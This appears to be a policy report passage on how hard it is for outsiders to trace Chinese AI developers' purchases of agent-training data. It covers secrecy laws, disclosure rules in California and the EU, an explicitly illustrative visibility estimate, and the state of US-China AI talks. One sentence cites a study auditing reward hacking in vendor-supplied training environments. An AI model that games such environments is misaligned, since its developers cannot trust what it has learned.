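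Under new border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, the government can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This type of ban has no fixed time limit, according to *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), a law-firm note. An engineer unsure whether describing a training method to a foreigner counted as exporting technology would have a new reason to keep quiet. Foreigners who give false information in a visa application can now be barred for one to five years, so a researcher who applied as a tourist to conduct interviews would risk more than before.

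It is unclear how much the reported limits affect foreign knowledge of data purchases. They apply to people doing advanced AI work, and there is no report that they cover purchasing staff. Chinese developers also took their data requests to the conference in Seoul, and foreigners still attended the one in Shanghai two months after Bloomberg's report.

### Secrecy in ordinary contracts

Business secrecy would hide most purchases even without these laws. As Hovde explains, suppliers work alongside a developer's researchers during training, so their staff often learn which skills the developer is trying to improve. Developers therefore insist on confidentiality. Many also pay extra for exclusive rights, which keep the data from competitors, so fewer people learn what it contains.

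Suppliers also hide the customer's identity from their own workers, as Mercor did with Katya. Other platforms give projects code names, so that workers can discuss a job without knowing who it is for. In China, an order may also pass through several subcontractors before anyone starts work. More workers see some part of a larger order, but the few people who know both the buyer and the subject are usually managers and salespeople with confidentiality agreements.

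Most of the companies on both sides are also private. Surge and Mercor, like Moonshot and UniPat, don't have to publish their accounts. American accounting rules require a listed company to report when one customer brings in at least 10 percent of its revenue, but the company can withhold the customer's name, as it can in China. If data companies in either country went public, analysts would learn a little more about them, but probably not who bought what.

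### Disclosure rules in America and Europe

The United States has no known general requirement to disclose purchases of training data. The closest law is California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Both laws also cover foreign developers that offer their models in those markets.

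| Rule | What the public learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures, Article 19 | Nothing about training data | The developer's answers, which go only to regulators |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | Sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed any | Prices, contracts and individual orders |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The main kinds of data, including whether the developer got private datasets from others | Sellers of datasets that are not publicly known, and prices |

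California's law comes closest to requiring the information analysts need, since a developer has to disclose whether it bought data and, in principle, from whom. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer could probably comply by writing that it uses commercial data suppliers, without saying that one of them built a simulated hospital. It is also unclear whether a simulated workplace counts as a dataset. Californian officials would find it hard to penalize a Beijing company that has no office or assets in the state.

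The European rule may be more useful for studying Chinese developers. It covers all of training, including post-training, and developers of downloadable models must publish the summary even though they are exempt from some of the Act's other duties. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A Chinese developer that offers a new model in Europe should therefore disclose whether it used private data from other companies and whether it trained on the output of other AI models. An analyst could read this without contacting anyone in China. The summary would not identify specific orders, but it could contradict a developer's claim to make all its own data.

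### How much Chinese law adds

Chinese reporters have Chinese phone numbers, can open the company databases and can meet insiders without attracting the suspicion a foreigner would. Yet they have not published a report that names the buyer, seller and product in any domestic sale of agent-training data. The restrictions on foreigners can't explain that, so contracts and private ownership probably hide most orders. This inference is uncertain because Chinese reporters are also subject to the espionage law and work under censorship.

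Chinese law matters more once an outside analyst has a plausible theory about who supplies a Chinese developer, because it leaves fewer safe ways to check the theory. In the United States, a lawsuit can bring a vendor's confidential documents before a court, and a former salesperson who talks to a journalist usually risks a claim for damages rather than an espionage charge. In China, the court may remove the names from its judgment or never publish it, and the former salesperson may reasonably fear prison.

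The two governments also differ in what they know. Chinese regulators have had a legal right to ask developers about their training data since 2023. In September 2025 Hovde was still urging American agencies to build basic knowledge of the labeling companies, their investors and their partnerships, and to learn what American vendors do overseas. Requiring vendors to report their foreign sales would give the agencies much of the information they lack, but no American law could give them the same information about a sale between two companies in China.

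## Following one order: how much an outside analyst could see

Whether a foreigner can learn of an order for agent-training data depends mostly on who fills it. Suppose a Beijing developer finds in January 2027 that its model is bad at closing a small company's monthly accounts. It wants 10,000 trajectories of accountants doing this work, delivered by the end of March, for a model it will release in June. At the 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per record that people in the trade quoted to 硅星人, the order would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or about $1.5 million to $4.4 million. That is plausible, since the 硅星人 article describes single orders worth millions or tens of millions of yuan as normal.

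### Four ways to fill the order

Using the developer's own staff would leave the fewest public records. If each trajectory takes three hours to perform, record and check, the job needs 30,000 hours, or about 60 people for three months. The time sheets and platform logs would stay inside the company. The developer might advertise for a few accountants in January, and in June it might describe the data in a technical report, as DeepSeek did for the coding tasks behind V3.2. Such a report can be more exact than anything reporters have learned about a purchase, but the developer decides whether to publish one.

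A Chinese specialist data company would sign a contract, issue an invoice that the tax authorities can see and receive a bank transfer. It would also need accountants, and its advertisements for them could reveal the subject of the data before the data existed. The buyer's name would stay private. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that domestic vendors supply China's leading developers with environments, many of them unreliable. They run an AI safety community in China, and many of their students work for the developers. They name no vendor or customer, as one would expect in a post that seeks the developers' cooperation.

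Contractors in a labeling base would suit this order badly, because the work needs an accountant. If the money flowed as it did in the 5-million-yuan order that Z Finance described, a student would do the work and receive 30 to 60 of every 1,000 yuan. This route creates the most contracts and involves the most people, but only the main contractor has to know the developer's name. In Guizhou, a contractor claiming a subsidy would have to show officials its contracts. The public would see the subsidy award about a year later, without the customer's name.

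An American vendor would hold the same kinds of documents as a Chinese one, but foreign reporters can more easily reach its staff, investors and rivals. Foreign sellers also include Appen, an Australian labeling company that increasingly serves Chinese model builders, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information.

| Route | Records | Who holds them | What an outsider could lawfully get | Delay |
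|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Time sheets, platform logs, job notices, perhaps a technical report | The developer | Job notices and any technical report | None for notices; until the model's release for a report |
| Chinese specialist company | Contract, invoice, payment, delivered files, advertisements for experts | Both companies, the bank and the tax authorities | Advertisements; the rest only if an insider talks to the press | Weeks for advertisements; often months for press reports |
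| Contractors in a labeling base | Several layers of contracts, delivery statements, subsidy claims | Each contractor; local officials for subsidized firms | Lists of subsidy awards without customers; workers' descriptions of the task | About a year for awards |
| American vendor | Contract, invoice, messages, contractors' work records, fundraising documents | The vendor, its investors and, in part, its contractors | Press reports based on documents; court filings if somebody sues | From a few months to more than a year |

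If the developer were listed in Hong Kong, its annual accounts would also show the payment only as part of a larger total. The accounts would be due by the end of April 2028, ten months after the model's release.

### Putting a number on it

A rough estimate of overall visibility multiplies each route's share of spending by the chance that an outsider traces a purchase there, then adds the results for the four routes. Spending means everything a developer pays for agent-training data, including its own employees' time. An outsider has traced a purchase when they can name the buyer, the seller and the general kind of work. **All the inputs are illustrative**, since nobody publishes the real ones.

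The two sets of shares describe a developer that makes most of its data, as the developers Lambert visited said they preferred to do, and a developer that buys most of its data.

| Route | Chance of tracing a purchase | Share, mostly makes | Contribution | Share, mostly buys | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | 0% | 70% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Chinese specialist company | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 20% | 0.40% |
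| Contractors in a labeling base | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.05% |
| American vendor | 10% | 15% | 1.50% | 45% | 4.50% |
| **Total** | | 100% | **1.75%** | 100% | **4.95%** |

On these numbers, an outsider would trace between 2 and 5 percent of spending. Own staff count for zero because nobody sells anything.

The 10 percent estimate for American vendors is based on the few discoveries so far. Reporters have connected Mercor with Alibaba on good evidence, and analysts have connected Surge with Moonshot and Z.ai on weak evidence, which makes one to three trading relationships. If a tenth of the $500 million that the six largest developers reportedly spend with American companies each year goes to agent-training data, it would pay for 11 to 34 orders of this size. One traced order out of 34 is 3 percent, and three out of 11 is 27 percent. Ten percent is probably generous, because reporters and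 analysts found relationships between companies, not individual orders. If more than a tenth of the money goes to agent-training data, there are also more orders that nobody has found.

There is no recorded case of an outside analyst finding an order like this one at a Chinese specialist company. If the whole Chinese budget, which Z Finance estimates at 1 to 2 billion yuan, went to such orders, it would cover 33 to 200 of them a year. By a statistical rule of thumb, when none of *n* cases has been found, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which gives an upper limit of between 1.5 and 9 percent here. The 2 percent figure is near the bottom of that range. The 1 percent for labeling bases is a guess.

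Changing one chance at a time shows which matters most.

| Chance of tracing a purchase from | Range tried | Total, mostly makes | Total, mostly buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American vendor | 3% to 27% | 0.7% to 4.3% | 1.8% to 12.6% |
| A Chinese specialist company | 0% to 9% | 1.6% to 2.5% | 4.6% to 6.4% |
| Contractors in a labeling base | 0% to 5% | 1.7% to 2.0% | 4.9% to 5.2% |

The result depends most on the chance of tracing an American sale, and next on the American share of spending. Moving 30 points of spending from the developer's own staff to American vendors adds 3 points to the total. The other inputs have little effect. In both cases, American sales account for about nine-tenths of the visibility but less than half of the spending.

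By this measure, a ban on American sales would remove most of the evidence. If all those orders moved to Chinese specialist companies, the total would fall from 1.75 to 0.55 percent for the developer that makes most of its data, and from 4.95 to 1.35 percent for the one that buys most of it. If the developers' own staff took over the work, the total would fall below half a percent for both.

Finding out that a developer buys data at all is easier than tracing a particular order. Suppose a developer has twenty jobs of this size in a year, divided among the routes in the proportions above. An outsider would then have a 31 percent chance of tracing at least one purchase by the developer that mostly makes its data, and a 65 percent chance for the one that mostly buys it. So far outsiders have linked one to three of the seven main developers, or 14 to 43 percent, to such purchases. This similarity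 is weaker support for the estimates than it seems, because the 10 percent chance came from the same three cases. The calculation also assumes that each order is discovered independently, but one leak from a vendor can expose all its customers at once.

Companies are also more secretive about some subjects than others, which an average doesn't show. A developer has little reason to hide orders for data on accounting but would be more careful with data for breaking into computer networks, so the chance of tracing the orders that would most worry an analyst is probably lower than any figure here.

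### Testing the shares against the market estimates

The two published market estimates do not match. The estimated $500 million a year spent with American vendors is about 3.4 billion yuan, while Z Finance puts the core advanced-data budget of all Chinese developers at 1 to 2 billion yuan. Spending with American vendors can't exceed the whole budget, so either the estimates measure different things or at least one is wrong.

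The two figures probably measure different things. The American figure covers all labeling, as EconoTimes points out, while Z Finance counts only "advanced" data. If much of the American total is ordinary labeling, both could be right.

The American share of advanced purchases then depends on how much of the $500 million is advanced. The only part attributed to named companies is the reported Chinese revenue of Mercor and AfterQuery, about $80 million (540 million yuan) a year. That would be roughly a quarter to a half of Z Finance's budget figure. But Z Finance may have meant only the money available to Chinese sellers. In that case the American 3.4 billion yuan is additional, and American vendors receive 63 to 77 percent of what developers spend on outside data.

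The shares in the visibility table fall inside this wide range. American vendors account for half of all purchases by the developer that mostly makes its data and 64 percent by the one that mostly buys it. Lowering the American share of purchases to a quarter for the first developer reduces its total to about 1.2 percent. Raising it to 77 percent for the second increases its total to 5.7 percent. The disagreement between the market estimates therefore matters less than it seems, as long as the chance of tracing an American sale stays near 10 percent.

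Neither estimate covers the developers' own staff, whose share is the least certain. Between half and nine-tenths of DeepSeek's researchers work on data, depending on whether one believes the founder or an unnamed insider, and nobody has put a value on their time. If a company cannot spend its approved budget for outside data well, that money may also go to in-house work.

### What a traced order would prove

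Even if the analyst learns that the Beijing developer bought 10,000 accounting trajectories from an American vendor, the purchase does not show what the model is for.

The developer might be preparing an accounting product, filling one gap in a general model, using the trajectories as a test, or supplying a business customer that wants its own model. The seller may not know the purpose either.

It would help to know who else received the data. An exclusive accounting dataset would be decent evidence that the developer cares about accounting, while a shared one might only show that the developer bought what was on sale. Barber and Denain found that exclusive rights cost four to five times the ordinary price, so an exclusive dataset could cost 40 to 150 million yuan.

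The subject of purchased training data is a weaker clue to a model's dangers than to the buyer's commercial plans. Accounting trajectories teach a model to read documents, fill in forms and recover from mistakes, which are useful skills in almost any office task, including a fraudulent one. An analyst worried about a particular capability would do better to test the released model. The purchase record is most useful before release, when there is no model to test, but the press has seldom reported purchases that early.

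### What governments could agree to disclose

Governments could learn far more than analysts if they required disclosure, and the US government could start alone. If American vendors had to report their foreign orders, and officials knew of 90 percent of them as a result, the visibility total for officials would rise to about 14 percent for the developer that mostly makes its own data and 41 percent for the one that mostly buys it. No other single change to the inputs would raise the total nearly as much. Officials would still not see anything made or sold inside China, which only the Chinese government could disclose.

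In August, two US senators introduced four bills on Chinese technology, one of which would require yearly reports on China's AI. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), that bill lists chips, data centers and models as subjects, but not training data.

Researchers have proposed ways for governments to check each other's AI development, but these also start from hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey methods for three example policy goals. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but argue that access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of checks for rules on large-scale development and deployment. Neither is designed to track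 purchases of training data. Methods that look for chips or measure electricity would miss these purchases, because 10,000 trajectories of five megabytes each fit on a memory stick.

Inspections could in principle cover data. A model practices in an environment on computers the developer owns or rents, so an inspector with access to those computers could see the tasks, however the developer obtained them. This is the only method that would reveal work by the developer's own staff. Developers would resist it because they pay extra to keep such data from competitors, and an inspector might leak it. A less intrusive option would be for each government to declare yearly how much its developers spent on agent-training data, by broad subject and without naming sellers.

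The talks between the United States and China have not reached this point. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before that meeting, the governments had not publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

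On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on guardrails but does not define them. The announced subjects of the talks do not include training data.

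The exchange on testing comes closest. Tests for agents use the same tasks, environments and verifiers that developers use for training, and these often come from the same sellers. Officials explaining how a developer tests a model for hacking skills would have to describe some of this material, but they could do so without disclosing what the developer had trained on.

Beijing may be moving away from disclosure. China's commerce ministry has reportedly begun consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting transfers of their key training data out of the country, Dagher writes. If Beijing considers that data too valuable to leave China, it is unlikely to volunteer a list of what its developers buy.

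Even if Washington agreed to yearly declarations, it would need a way to check them. Officials could compare the declared Chinese total with the sales American vendors reported, and a total smaller than those sales would be false. This check would work only while American companies were still allowed to sell, and it would not cover data that Chinese developers make themselves or buy in China.
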